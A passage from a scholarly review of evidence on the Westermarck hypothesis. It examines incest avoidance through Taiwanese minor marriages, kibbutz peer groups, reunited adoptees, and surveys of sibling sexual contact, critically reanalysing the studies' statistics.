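The index has a more serious flaw. Wolf describes it as an estimate of what fertility would have been if nobody had divorced. Read (2014), in *Incest Taboos and Kinship*, correctly points out that such an estimate should add the births that divorce prevented, not subtract them, and should also add the years of marriage that the couples missed. The index makes sense only as a score for how badly marriages went, with an arbitrary penalty of five births for each divorce. Using the fertility and divorce rates separately is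 safer, and by both measures marriages went better when the wife had arrived later.

The aversion was far from total, since even wives who had arrived as babies went on to have children. Rantala (2011), a review of the evidence in humans, concludes that the aversion produced by early association doesn't remove desire altogether, probably because the mind uses several cues to kinship. That fits these couples, who had grown up together but didn't share whatever facial likeness or smell real siblings have.

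### Poverty, ill-treatment and low status

Poverty might also explain the lower fertility of minor marriages, since poor families had reason to avoid an expensive wedding and poor women may have been less healthy. But Mattison and colleagues note that families at every level of wealth adopted girls. Poverty would also explain why fertility depended on the age at which the girl arrived only if the poorest families had adopted the youngest girls.

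Ill-treatment is a more plausible explanation. Ethnographers reported that families routinely beat adopted daughters-in-law and gave them less to eat. A girl who arrived as a baby would have suffered this for longer than one who arrived at ten, so ill-treatment could produce the same trend as sexual aversion.

If families had neglected adopted girls badly enough to damage their health, more of these girls should have died, as earlier studies had found. Mattison and colleagues tested this with the registers of 13 places between 1906 and 1945, which covered about 36,000 girls, roughly a fifth of them adopted. They counted a girl as adopted only from the year of her adoption. Otherwise, adopted girls would have looked healthier, because babies who died before anyone could adopt them would all have counted as unadopted. The researchers also accounted for the household's occupation and place of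 residence. Adopted girls were no more likely to die than daughters who stayed with their parents, and may have been less likely to.

A later analysis, *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, suggests that parents may have neglected the daughters they kept, who would need dowries and whose children would belong to other families. Parents beat their own children too. Brides in major marriages had therefore often had hard childhoods as well, which makes ill-treatment a less likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of marriage. The results don't rule it out, because adoptive parents may have chosen the sturdiest babies, and poor feeding can reduce a woman's fertility without killing her.

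Wolf tested more directly whether adoption did the damage by studying girls raised as daughters-in-law who married another man, for example because the boy died or the match fell through. They had grown up in the same conditions as the others, but their husbands were strangers. If those conditions had harmed their health or their capacity for marriage, they too should have had few children and many divorces, especially if they had left their parents as babies. Wolf found that they didn't. He concluded that the low fertility and frequent divorces came from marrying the boy they had grown up with.

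This is the best evidence against ill-treatment and poor health as explanations, although girls whose matches fell through may have differed from the rest. A headstrong girl who refused her foster brother, for instance, might have done well in any marriage she accepted. The reports of affairs also count against these explanations, since one wouldn't expect illness or exhaustion to make a woman more likely to take a lover.

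The comparison does not rule out low status as an explanation, because these women had moved from a despised form of marriage to a more respectable one. Read cites the sociologist Gregory Leavitt's objection that Wolf hadn't allowed for the ridicule that minor marriage attracted. But every couple in the table had a minor marriage, so ridicule can't easily explain why wives who arrived at nine had so many more children than wives who arrived as babies.

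Wolf's paper doesn't give a fertility rate for major marriages. If the rate of 185 for minor marriages is 40% below it, the rate for major marriages would be about 308, which is higher than the rate for minor marriages at any age of arrival. This calculation is rough, because the 40% comes from a partly different set of marriages, but it suggests that even girls who met their husbands at 12 or 13 had somewhat fewer children than brides in major marriages. A shared early childhood can't be the reason for that, so something else might explain part of the gap between minor and major marriages.

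### Aversion or taboo

Read offers a different explanation for the couples' unhappiness. The boy and girl grew up as brother and sister, and apparently learned only around the time of the wedding that they weren't. The marriage then required them to do something they had always regarded as incest. On this view, the couples were distressed at breaking a cultural rule, and we don't need an evolved response to living together to explain their unhappiness.

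Read calculated divorce rates for wives who had arrived in their future husbands' homes before their first birthday. The rate was level for husbands who had been under four at the time and fell steadily with age among those who had been older. Read argues that a boy of three or younger would not later remember the girl's arrival and would take her for his sister, while an older boy would know she was not.

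The wives' figures don't fit this account. A girl who arrived at two would remember her arrival no better than a newborn would, yet fertility rose from 185 to 210 between those ages. The husbands' fertility doesn't follow their divorce rate either. It stayed between 179 and 191 for husbands who were one to seven years old when their wives arrived, although a boy of six would certainly remember a baby arriving from another family. Few children are likely to have stayed ignorant in villages where nearly half the women had married this way.

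These marriages don't fully show whether sexual aversion comes from living together in childhood or from being told to think of someone as a sibling, because people raised as siblings have usually experienced both. The 2007 result on men's disgust at sex with step-siblings and adopted siblings favours living together as the cause, but it is based on very few pairs.

### Whose aversion it was

The sexologist Havelock Ellis had suggested that women feel the aversion more strongly than men. Wolf tested this by comparing husbands of different ages whose wives had arrived in their first year of life. The husband's age when she arrived made almost no difference up to seven, so the aversion seemed to be the wife's.

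Fertility jumped to 238 for husbands who had been eight. Wolf took this to mean that the couple had to be close enough in age to play together, and that a boy already at school would not have formed the same bond with a baby. But husbands who had been nine to twelve averaged about 186, no higher than those who had been under eight. Wolf sets those figures aside because there are so few of them, so his explanation rests mainly on the figure for age eight.

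About 5% of wives in minor marriages had been in the household when their husband was born. Some couples without a son adopted a girl because they believed this would help them have a son. When the wife had been under five at her husband's birth, fertility was 193, compared with 185 in marriages where she was the baby and he was under five. (Wolf gives the second figure as 180, but the rows of the table average 185.) The index was 131 compared with 120, though Wolf gives the first figure as 133.

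The clearest test comes from wives who were three to five years old when their husband was born. If only the wife's age at first meeting mattered, their fertility rate should match the average of about 230 for wives who met an older husband at the same ages. It was about 177. Wolf concludes that men and women are equally sensitive, and that the strength of the aversion depends on the younger partner's age when they meet. However, these wives had joined the household before the boy's birth, many of them presumably as babies, so any lasting harm from early adoption would also have lowered their fertility.

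In most minor marriages the wife was the younger partner, and her age when she arrived decided how the marriage went, which suggests that she was the one who felt the aversion. But a wife in a traditional Chinese family had very little power, and could hardly have refused her husband for years or obtained a divorce that his family regarded as a disaster. Wolf thinks that the husband must have felt the aversion too, which makes it odd that his own age when she arrived had no effect.

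Wolf discusses three possible solutions:

- The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby observed that children begin to play mainly with their own sex from about the third year. The younger partner would be the last to join such a group, so her age would determine how much the two had played together.
- The anthropologist Hill Gates suggested that children whom the same woman has breastfed come to smell alike. A husband would then be put off by any girl his mother had nursed, whatever his own age at the time. This doesn't explain why girls who arrived after three, when nursing was over, were also affected.
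- Wolf's own proposal is that a small girl becomes attached to an older boy as she would to a parent, and so prompts him to look after her. Attachment and care evolved together with the avoidance of incest, so both partners come to feel that sex is out of place.

Wilson, in *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment*, develops the third idea into a general rule that humans share with other primates. Anyone who forms a caring attachment to another person while either is a child later feels sexually indifferent or inhibited toward that person. This rule covers parents and children as well as children who grow up together. It is hard to test against the registers because they don't record who looked after whom. They do record the deaths and adoptions of infants, as Wolf points out, so researchers could estimate which mothers had milk when the girl arrived and test Gates's idea.

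In 2009 Debra Lieberman reinterpreted the Taiwanese data using the two cues from the 2007 model. When a mother brought home a baby girl, her son saw her care for the baby, and often nurse her, so he had the MPA cue whether he was two or six. The girl had no such evidence about him and had to rely on the years they lived together. If she was older when she arrived, she had spent fewer years with the boy, and he had not seen his mother care for her as a newborn. Her age on arrival would therefore affect both partners' feelings, while his age at the time would matter little.

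This account explains Wolf's puzzle without assuming that powerless wives could refuse their husbands. It also fits the wives who arrived before their husbands were born. A girl of four who watched her adoptive mother nurse the newborn boy had the strong cue herself, and he had lived with her all his life. The account fits the fertility trend less well. A cue that depends on seeing a newborn should produce a sharp change between girls who arrived at age zero and those who arrived at age one, but fertility rises by similar amounts at each of the first few ages (12, 13, 19 and 9). The account could still hold if a mother's care of a toddler is also evidence of kinship, though weaker, but the cue would then be less precise than the one in the 2007 study.

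### The first three years

Wolf also concluded that children go through a sensitive period in their first three years, when living together has an unusually strong effect. Fertility rose by 53 points between arrival at age 0 and arrival at age 4, but by only 36 points between arrival at 4 and at 12. Wolf accepted that meeting at any age before ten made some difference.

In the registers, as in the 2007 data, a sensitive period is hard to distinguish from a simple count of years, because girls who arrived earlier had also lived with the boy for longer. If only the number of years mattered, the line should be fairly straight. The fertility rate bends at about age four, as a sensitive period would predict, but the index rises more evenly up to age nine. Lieberman's account could also explain the bend, because the boy had seen his mother care for the girls who arrived very young.

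In *Sibling Incest Avoidance*, a review of Wolf's work, Lieberman and Symons (1998) warned that it takes many inferences to get from such records to what people feel. Births depend on health, breastfeeding and how often husbands are away, as well as on desire. Later researchers therefore asked people directly.

Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, surveyed 1,163 students in Wuhan, China, and analysed the 322 whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. The students read about an adult brother and sister who share a home and begin a consensual sexual relationship. They rated how disgusting this was and how comfortable they would feel with the pair, and Luo added the two ratings into a score of up to 14.

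Luo reasoned that siblings born less than three years apart interact most intensely when very young, so they should be more averse to incest if there is a sensitive period for developing that aversion. Luo expected this effect only in men who lacked MPA (seeing their mother care for the sibling as a newborn), on the grounds that women are averse to incest even after little contact.

The results matched these predictions. Among the 75 men without MPA, nearly all of them younger brothers, those within three years of their sister's age averaged 9.85, and those further apart averaged 7.15. The difference remained after Luo controlled for the total years they had lived together. Age gaps made no detectable difference for women or for men with MPA, although there were only 31 men with MPA.

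This is weak support for a sensitive period. Younger brothers have almost always lived with their sister from birth, whatever the age gap, so her behaviour towards them varied but not whether they had lived together in the first three years. Luo also tried cut-offs of two, four, five and six years, and only the three-year one still predicted the scores after accounting for years together. Luo points out that MPA could also explain the result, because a boy born soon after his sister may remember their mother caring for her as a small child. Luo leaves the question open and proposes studying orphans who grew up with their sisters but without a mother figure.

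### Cousins who grow up together

In some Arab communities, a man traditionally marries the daughter of his father's brother. Sons there often settle near their father, so the children of two brothers grow up side by side. In 1983, Justine McCabe published a study of such marriages in a Lebanese village. *Karo Batak Cousin Marriage, Cosocialization, and the Westermarck Hypothesis* (Kushnick and Fessler, 2011) quotes her description of these cousins as having "constant interaction from birth", including eating and sleeping in each other's homes. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, their marriages produced significantly fewer children and more divorces than the other marriages in her comparison.

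Read objects that the cousins also thought of each other as siblings, so the taboo could again be responsible. Read also points out that McCabe reported sexual apathy rather than aversion, and that such marriages don't generally go badly in Arab societies. This last point would be less of a problem for Westermarck's hypothesis if cousins elsewhere live further apart, but nobody has shown that the success of these marriages varies with how closely the cousins grew up.

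Kushnick and Fessler studied the Karo Batak of Sumatra, among whom many cousins grew up apart. The ideal match for a Karo man is his mother's brother's daughter, or a more distant cousin on the same side. Only 4% of marriages in one study followed this ideal, and people said that such cousins felt like siblings. Using records of where couples settled after marriage, Kushnick and Fessler estimated that between 29% and 42% of the closer cousins had grown up in the same village, and between 13% and 20% of the more distant ones. Being raised together therefore can't explain why most of these pairs avoided marrying. Kushnick and Fessler suggest that some people felt the aversion themselves, and that the idea of the cousin as a sister then spread to others who had hardly met theirs.

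## Children raised in kibbutz peer groups

In Taiwan parents chose the spouses, so Wolf could only study how the marriages turned out. In Israel, researchers could see which partners people chose for themselves after growing up together. Kibbutzim are rural communities that Zionists influenced by Marxism began founding in the early twentieth century. Members owned property in common, and until the early 1980s most kibbutzim also raised children communally.

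Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, describe how kibbutz peer groups were raised. From birth, a child lived in a children's house with others of about the same age, under a trained caregiver. The children ate, washed and slept there, and spent two to four hours each afternoon with their parents. A typical group had about 15 members and changed little until they were 18. No rule forbade them to marry each other. Growing up together gave them the full coresidence cue to kinship, but they didn't see their own mothers caring for the other children in the group.

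### The marriage surveys

According to a Pearson textbook, the sociologist Yonina Talmon examined 125 couples from the second generation of three well-established kibbutzim. She reported in 1964 that none of the couples had grown up together in the same peer group from birth.

The anthropologist Joseph Shepher published a much larger survey in 1971, covering 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and nearly all the second-generation adults. Only 14 couples came from the same peer group, and none of those had been together throughout their first six years. (The paper's abstract, which PsychTable reproduces, reports no marriages within a group, presumably because it leaves out these 14.) Shepher also studied all 65 second-generation members of one kibbutz and found no sexual activity between adolescents who had been born into the same group. Shapiro, in *The Nuclear Family and Its Derivations*,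 repeats the explanation one informant gave, "We sat on the same pottie together."

Shepher concluded that children undergo "negative imprinting", a process complete by age six that makes them avoid their companions as sexual partners. He based the age limit on the 14 couples. Luo points out that eight of the couples had joined the same group only after age six, but 12 had done so only after age three, so the data would support a limit of three equally well.

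### How many marriages to expect by chance

Of the 2,769 marriages Shepher studied, 14 (0.5%) were between members of the same peer group. This is evidence of avoidance only if people who felt no aversion would have married within their group more often. Shepher calculated that without aversion about 4% of the marriages, or 111, would have been within the group, about eight times as many as he found.

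The expected number of marriages between peers depends on how many other partners people could have chosen. Suppose a young man has seven girls in his group and picks a wife at random from all the women he knows. If he knows 175 women, he will marry a peer 4% of the time. If he knows 1,400, he will do so 0.5% of the time, which would produce Shepher's 14 couples without any aversion. Almost everyone served in the army after school and met many possible partners there. But people don't choose at random, and they are more likely to marry someone they know well, which would raise the expected number.

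Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reports that John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data in 1985 and found about as many marriages within peer groups as one would expect, given the other partners available. According to the encyclopedia article *Incest taboo*, Hartung found that 200 of 2,516 marriages were between people from the same kibbutz, although they had met tens of thousands of others in the army before marrying.

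Hartung's figure allows a fairer comparison, because people from other groups in the same kibbutz were also familiar neighbours. If Shepher's 14 couples are among the 200, they make up 7%. If young people had chosen evenly from six neighbouring age groups, about 33 of the 200 marriages would have been within a group. With ten age groups, the number would have been about 20. By this rough calculation, marriages between peers were 30% to 60% rarer than expected, a much smaller shortfall than Shepher found.

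Talmon's result depends on the same assumption. If 4% of people would marry within their group by chance, she should have found about five such couples, and finding none would be very unlikely. If only 0.5% would, finding none is the most likely result.

In Shepher's data, all 14 marriages within peer groups were between people who had been apart for some of their first six years. This is harder to explain by the number of available partners, because the army and the small size of the groups limited these marriages as much as marriages between children who had been together from birth. Even if half of all the pairs in these groups had been apart for some of those years, the chance that all 14 marriages would come from those pairs is 1 in 16,384. This is the best evidence for Westermarck's hypothesis in the marriage records.

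However, the sociologist Gregory Leavitt objected that the theory had not predicted a limit of six years, and that Shepher had chosen it to fit his findings. Shepher's argument also depends on how many children joined their groups late. Some groups took in children from the city at around 13, and groups from different kibbutzim often went to high school together. If 80% of pairs had been apart for part of early childhood, all 14 marriages would come from those pairs by chance about 4% of the time.

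### Whether the kibbutz discouraged such marriages

Shepher held that the avoidance was entirely voluntary and that parents would have liked their children to marry within the group. According to Shor and Simchai, his only evidence for the parents' preference was a joking remark by one parent to a boy found in a girl's bed. The Pearson textbook also says that parents encouraged such marriages, but Talmon herself wrote that the peer group discouraged love affairs between its members. The ethnographer Melford Spiro reported in 1958 that parents and schools opposed sex between pupils. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim wrote that everyone in the kibbutz agreed it was wrong for these children to desire each other, and Rabin compared the prohibition to the taboo between brother and sister.

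Shepher replied that none of this was evidence of a ban on marriage. This is fair, because disapproval of sex between teenagers doesn't explain why people in their twenties married someone from outside their group. But the disapproval could last into adulthood. One of Shor and Simchai's interviewees had a long relationship with a former peer when both were in their mid-twenties, and other people who had grown up in kibbutzim asked whether it was incest. Other interviewees had never felt pressure, so the kibbutzim evidently differed.

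### Interviews with former peers

Shor and Simchai thought marriages were a poor measure of desire, so in 2006 they interviewed 60 people aged 24 to 70 from 22 kibbutzim. All had lived with the same peer group from birth until at least age six. They rated their attraction to their peers on a five-point scale from strong aversion to strong attraction. The interviewers explained aversion as what people often feel at the thought of sex with a sibling.

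Twenty interviewees reported strong attraction to at least one peer, 12 reported moderate attraction and 26 reported indifference. Only two, both women, reported aversion. Men reported attraction much more often (24 of 32) than women (8 of 28). About ten people said their attraction to peers was as strong as to anyone else, while others described it as somewhat weaker.

Only three interviewees reported consensual intercourse with a peer. Half of the interviewees said they hadn't wanted to damage the group, and a quarter had feared rejection, which is worse when one has to go on living with the person. Those who acted on their attraction did so when the group had broken up or was about to. One woman began an affair with a former peer when he visited her in New York after their army service, and it ended in Israel.

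Of the 20 women who felt no attraction, 18 said boys their own age had seemed immature. Girls in any school might say the same, so this part of the avoidance may have nothing to do with growing up together. But ten of the 28 people who felt no attraction said their peers had been like siblings, as Westermarck would have expected.

Shor and Simchai argue that close-knit groups suppress desire because a couple would threaten the group's unity. In their statistical model, the odds of attraction were about 80 to 110 times higher in loose groups than in close-knit ones. That effect is implausibly large, and the estimate is very unstable because the model has six predictors and only 60 people. Interviewees in close-knit groups also often described their peers as being like siblings, so Westermarck would also have predicted less attraction in those groups.

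In *The role of sexual imprinting and the Westermarck effect in mate choice*, Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011) objected that interviewers may hear what they expect and that interviewees may exaggerate to please them. Shor and Simchai had anticipated this. They hid their hypotheses and argued that people would be more likely to conceal feelings the kibbutz had disapproved of than to invent them.

Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell argued in 2012 that many of Shor and Simchai's younger interviewees had grown up in a "kibbutz lite". By the 1970s, children in some kibbutzim slept at home and spent about as much time with their peers as children in ordinary day care, which could explain why attraction was more common among younger interviewees. Shor and Simchai replied in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012) that they had interviewed only people who had spent at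 least their first six years in the full communal system, and that most had spent their whole childhood in it. They attribute the generational difference to the sexual revolution of the late 1960s, which made younger people freer to feel desire and to talk about it.

The more serious weakness is that the interviews had no comparison group. Shor and Simchai counted people as attracted if they had desired even one peer. The men had about six girls in their groups. If a man had a one in five chance of being attracted to each girl, independently of the others, about three-quarters of men would be attracted to at least one, as the interviews found. For women, a chance of about one in twenty for each boy would match the interviews. Most people could have been indifferent to most of their peers. Nobody knows whether these chances are lower than among ordinary classmates. Shor later suggested a comparison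 between peers raised together and the city children who joined the groups at around 13.

### Lieberman and Lobel's survey

In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel published a survey of 49 people who grew up in kibbutzim. The participants listed the peers they grew up with and rated how they would react to kissing or having sex with each opposite-sex peer. They also answered questions about how much they would do for these peers.

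People were more altruistic towards peers they had lived with for longer. They knew these peers weren't their relatives, so the result doesn't depend on a belief about kinship. But, as with the step-siblings in the 2007 study, people may simply do more for old friends.

Friendship is a less likely explanation for the results on sex. Men who had lived with a female peer for longer found the idea of sex with her less appealing, but Shor reports that women found the idea more appealing the longer they had lived with a male peer. Neither Westermarck's hypothesis nor the kinship index predicts the result in women. The survey therefore supports the aversion only in men, although men remembered being attracted more often than women did.

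Even the men's aversion was mild. On a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction), they averaged −2.05 in one sample and −1.39 in the other. Their scores varied widely (standard deviations of 5.85 and 6.76). If the scores followed a bell curve, more than a third of the men scored above zero. Shor points out that there was again no comparison with other acquaintances, and that many participants may have been married by then, which could have made them disapprove of sex with anyone but their spouse.

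The mild aversion between kibbutz peers is a problem for the 2007 model, in which living together for 14 to 18 years has about as much effect as seeing one's mother care for a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA). Many peers had lived together for that long, so under the model they should have been about as averse to each other as siblings are. One possible explanation is that the children went to different parents every afternoon, which the mind could treat as evidence that they weren't siblings.

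Shor, however, argues that the incest taboo matters more than living together. When participants ranked ten acts by how wrong they were, with 1 as the worst, sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76 and sex between kibbutz classmates 8.86, even though kibbutz children spent more time with their peers than with their siblings. Older siblings might have seen their mother with the new baby on afternoon visits, and this cue could account for part of the difference. Younger siblings had no such cue, so the taboo is a more likely explanation for them. Lieberman and Lobel suspected that participants had exaggerated their disgust at sibling incest to seem normal.

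### Three measures of avoidance

Shor argues that the interviews and the survey conflict less than they seem to, because the interviews counted attraction to any peer at any time, especially in adolescence, while the survey averaged adults' present feelings about all their peers. Suppose a man grew up with six girls, desired one of them at 16 and still does, and is mildly put off by the other five. If he rates the first at 6 and each of the others at −4, his average is about −2.3, so the survey would count him as averse even though the interviews would count him as attracted. If he then married a woman he met in the army, Shepher would count the marriage as one outside the group.

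Each measure also misses something that the others record. Marriage records show whom people married, but a person may desire a peer and still marry someone else. Memories of attraction include desires that people never acted on, but decades may have distorted those memories. Ratings of how people feel about sex with each peer can show whether those feelings vary with the years they spent together, but may not reflect what they felt as teenagers.

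Shor accepts that growing up together seems to reduce attraction without eliminating it. Westermarck made a stronger claim, writing of an innate aversion. Shor and Simchai's interviews are strong evidence against a general aversion but much weaker evidence against a reduction in attraction. Shor adds that reduced attraction wouldn't be enough to prevent incest without a taboo or a fear of the social consequences.

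### How the kibbutz differs from Taiwan

In *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, Wolf uses the kibbutzim and Taiwanese minor marriage as natural experiments on the same question, but under nearly opposite conditions. The Taiwanese couples had little choice, so their reluctance showed mainly in births and divorces. Kibbutz peers were under no pressure to marry each other and had many other possible partners. Even a slight preference for someone else would have been enough to make marriages between peers rare, so their rarity can't show how strong any aversion was.

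The kibbutz evidence avoids some of the objections to Wolf's. Kibbutz children hadn't been given away by their parents, and the group didn't treat the girls as inferior newcomers. But kibbutz peers were the same age, which may have made the boys less attractive to the girls, whereas most husbands in minor marriages were older than their wives. Kibbutz peers also lacked a shared mother figure. If Lieberman is right that a Taiwanese boy's aversion came partly from watching his mother care for the adopted girl, aversion should be weaker in the kibbutz.

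## Relatives separated in childhood who meet as adults

In Taiwan and the kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up closely together. Adoption can produce the reverse, such as a brother and sister who share half their genes but have never lived together. If people avoid sex with relatives because of cues such as years in the same house, relatives who first meet as adults should feel no particular aversion to each other, and some do report falling in love.

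Wilson argues that these reunions could provide more decisive evidence than the Taiwanese or kibbutz cases, but that hardly anyone has studied them. In Taiwan and the kibbutzim, a shared childhood came with other things that might have dampened desire, such as the low status of minor marriage or the wish to hold a peer group together. Relatives who meet as adults did not grow up together, and some are attracted to each other even though they know about the incest taboo.

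### Where the phrase came from

This attraction is usually called "genetic sexual attraction". Barbara Gonyo, who founded a Chicago support group for adopted people and their newly found relatives, made the phrase known in the late 1980s. *A Family Affair*, a 2003 Guardian article by Kirsta, credits Gonyo with coining it, though she may have first heard it at an adoption conference some years earlier. Adoption laws had loosened in the mid-1970s, making it easier for adopted people to trace their families, and agencies began to hear from clients alarmed by their feelings after a reunion.

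Gonyo, who wasn't a researcher, thought the feelings came from a stage of bonding that the relatives had missed, and that this late need for closeness might or might not become sexual. The New York psychotherapist Joe Soll prefers "genetic attraction" to "genetic sexual attraction", because many clients want closeness and not sex. Both names imply a genetic cause, which is the part of the idea with the least evidence.

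### Greenberg and Littlewood's cases

In 2019 Wilson still knew of only one academic study of this attraction. *Post-adoption incest and phenotypic matching* (Greenberg and Littlewood, 1995) described people who had felt it after tracing their biological relatives. Maurice Greenberg was a psychiatrist who had advised the Post-Adoption Centre, a British counselling service. According to Kirsta, he interviewed eight adopted men and women and analysed another 40 cases that the centre had reported. Vasil's *Genetic Sexual Attractions*, a press report on one of Greenberg's talks, puts the number of interviews at ten.

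Typically, people had been looking for someone to become attached to, and then recognised themselves in the relative they found. Many told Greenberg that it was like looking in a mirror. Greenberg and Littlewood argued that such cases challenge both Westermarck and Freud, and that early attachments and later matching of traits both limit whom adults desire.

The cases don't clearly count against Westermarck, because he expected aversion only between people who had lived closely together, and these relatives hadn't. When Greenberg asked interviewees whether they could feel the same desire for a member of their adoptive family, they shuddered. The taboo covers blood relatives at least as strictly as adoptive ones, so it can't easily explain why they desired a blood relative but felt revulsion at the idea of desiring an adoptive one. Growing up together can explain the difference, but so can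 a version of Freud's theory in which children learn to suppress desire for the people they live with, and so never learn to suppress it for a mother or sister they didn't know.

The cases show that shared genes don't always prevent attraction, but not how common such attraction is, because they include only people who reported it. The centre had about 3,000 new clients a year by 2003. Forty cases would be 1.3% of one year's clients, but it is unclear how many of those clients had met a relative, and others may have felt attraction without reporting it.

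Most interviewees had also spent the time before the reunion in great excitement, imagining the relative. Greenberg suggested that adults have few ways to express such intense feelings, and that sex is sometimes the only one they know. If so, people might react the same way to a stranger whom an agency had wrongly identified as their sister.

### How often it happens

Kirsta reports the Post-Adoption Centre's estimate that up to half of reunions involve some attraction, from a passing feeling to an obsession. Later writers presented this estimate as a research finding. HuffPost UK's *Genetic Sexual Attraction* attributes the 50% figure to academics at University College London and applies it to "strong sexual feelings". *Is it incest?* (Jane, 2014), a post on a website for birth mothers, quotes The Independent as crediting a study from the same university, in almost the words Kirsta uses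 for the centre's estimate. Greenberg worked at University College London, which may be how the confusion began. A study made up of people who report the attraction can't show how common it is, so the figure is only the counsellors' impression of their own clients.

DNA databases provide a proper count, but only of births to close relatives. Zhang (2024), in The Atlantic, reports an unpublished analysis of the UK Biobank, the health database that Yengo and colleagues also searched. The geneticist Jim Wilson found that about one person in 7,000 had parents who were first-degree relatives, such as a brother and sister. A 1975 psychiatric textbook had put the frequency of incest at one in a million.

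We can learn almost nothing about reunions from the new figure. The database's volunteers were born before the early 1970s, and adopted people gained easier access to their records only later in that decade. Most of the parents had presumably lived in the same household, where one may have coerced the other. Zhang adds that consumer DNA tests are now revealing many more such births, but these tests can't show whether the parents grew up together.

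Children of the same sperm or egg donor usually grow up apart too. Kirsta reports that in 2003 the Post-Adoption Centre's deputy director expected attraction between donor relatives to become a serious problem. There still seems to be no published rate of such attraction among donor relatives or among relatives reunited after adoption.

### Missing cue or attractive likeness

Discussions of genetic sexual attraction often mix two explanations. One is that relatives who grew up apart missed the cue that usually inhibits attraction, so they are attracted to each other about as often as strangers are. The other is that people are drawn to those who resemble them, which would make relatives attract each other more than strangers do. Guidance from Warwickshire County Council suggests reasons of the second kind, including similar looks and temperament, ease with people like oneself, and an unconscious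 memory of the family's smell.

Rantala and Marcinkowska similarly take attraction between reunited twins as a hint that similarity attracts. But twins who grew up apart lack the cue of having lived together as children, and some attraction between them would also be expected for that reason.

Most people feel little attraction to most strangers they meet. If strong attraction occurred at half of all reunions, the lack of an inhibition from growing up together couldn't explain it alone, and likeness or the emotion of the reunion would have to play a part. If it occurred at 2% of reunions, the lack of an inhibition might be enough. The 50% figure therefore doesn't help the case for Westermarck's hypothesis.

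The best test would use relatives who don't know they are related, because that removes the emotion of a reunion. If 100,000 donor-conceived men each had ten unknown half-sisters among 100,000 possible partners and chose at random, about ten of the men would end up with a half-sister. If likeness doubled a half-sister's chance of being chosen, about 20 would, so even a doubling would be hard to detect without a very large register.

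An easier test would be to show people photographs of half-siblings they have never met, mixed with photographs of strangers, and ask how attractive each face is. The missing-cue explanation predicts equal ratings, and the likeness explanation predicts higher ratings for the half-siblings. If likeness causes attraction, attraction should also be more common between full siblings who grew up apart than between half-siblings who grew up apart. Blended photographs have given mixed results so far. In *An experimental test of the Westermarck effect*, women found faces resembling their siblings less attractive than average, and men found them more attractive.

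Both explanations could be partly right. Rantala and Marcinkowska describe experiments in which Japanese quail avoided mating with the birds they had grown up with, but were still attracted to others that looked similar. If humans worked like this, a man would find the family resemblance attractive in a sister who grew up elsewhere, because he would lack the childhood familiarity that normally suppresses the attraction.

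### Siblings who spent part of childhood apart

Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman studied siblings who had lost only part of the cue that comes from living together. In their 1993 survey, long early separation was associated with more intercourse between siblings but less sexual contact of other kinds. According to the abstract in PsychTable, physical closeness at home made no difference.

Bevc and Silverman (2000), in *Early separation and sibling incest*, tested this again with 170 people, mostly from the Toronto area. They compared people who reported potentially procreative contact with a sibling after childhood, people who reported only other sexual contact, and people who reported none. Long early separation was again associated with potentially procreative contact but not with other sexual contact. (The paper's abstract reverses the earlier result, describing separation as having inhibited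 procreative contact.) This time, both groups with sexual contact reported more physical closeness in childhood than the group without, which is the opposite of what one would expect if closeness always produced aversion.

Bevc and Silverman concluded that living together early in life creates a barrier to sexual acts that could lead to pregnancy but doesn't remove sexual interest in general. Fessler and Navarrete, in *Third-party attitudes toward sibling incest*, find this odd, since other sexual behaviour normally leads up to intercourse and a mechanism against inbreeding would work better if it prevented both. A simpler explanation for the 1993 pattern is that separated siblings have fewer opportunities for any contact while they live apart, which could make non-procreative sexual contact rarer.

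Fessler and Navarrete's other objection is more damaging. Families that separate young children often have other troubles, and Bevc and Silverman didn't control for conflict or violence at home. In Bevc's earlier work, people who had had sexual experience with a sibling came from poorer and more crowded homes, moved house more often and reported more family discord. Any of these could be associated with both separation and incest.

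If the finding is real, it favours a sensitive period. In the 2007 model, the mind counts years lived together up to about 18, so losing one or two should make little difference. Losing early years could matter much more if those years have a special effect.

### Half-siblings and step-siblings in the 2024 survey

Babchishin and colleagues surveyed 1,863 adults and measured several of the family problems that Bevc and Silverman had left out. They found higher rates of sexual contact among half-siblings and step-siblings. This fits the missing-cue explanation, because step-siblings usually start living together later. It doesn't fit the idea that genetic likeness attracts, since step-siblings are no more alike genetically than strangers.

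Rantala and Marcinkowska report a similar pattern for fathers. In a Finnish survey of about 9,000 girls aged 15, 0.2% reported abuse by their biological father, and abuse by stepfathers was around 15 times as common. The survey had no question about whether the biological father had been present in the girl's early childhood. Other studies have found abuse more likely when he had been absent.

However, blended families differ from others in more than their kinship cues. The table shows how some of the factors that Babchishin and colleagues measured were related to sexual contact between siblings. An odds ratio below 1 means contact was less common among people who scored higher on that factor, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common. The adjusted figures hold the other factors constant.

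| Factor | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Close proximity in childhood | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Physical resemblance | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MPA (mother seen caring for the newborn) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Childhood neglect | 2.23 | 1.15 |
| Sexual abuse by a parent | 9.20 | 3.67 |
| Disgust at sibling incest | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Abuse by a parent was by far the strongest of these factors, and it remained significant after adjustment. The kinship cues had weak effects at best. Babchishin and colleagues count an odds ratio as meaningfully large only if it is below 0.76 or above 1.31, and none of the three cues met either threshold, even before adjustment. The adjusted analysis didn't include sibling type, so the higher rates among half-siblings and step-siblings could partly reflect family problems.

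Participants found the survey through social media, research websites and classified advertisements. The 13% rate of reported contact is therefore not an estimate for the general population, although the rates in Germany (12.1%) and North America (13.5%) were similar.

Proximity and resemblance both lost significance after adjustment, but for different reasons. The estimate for proximity moved from 0.83 to 1.03, so its apparent effect disappeared, perhaps because the analysis also adjusted for disgust and sexual interest. The estimate for resemblance hardly changed, but it became too imprecise to be significant because the adjusted analysis covered only 1,311 people.

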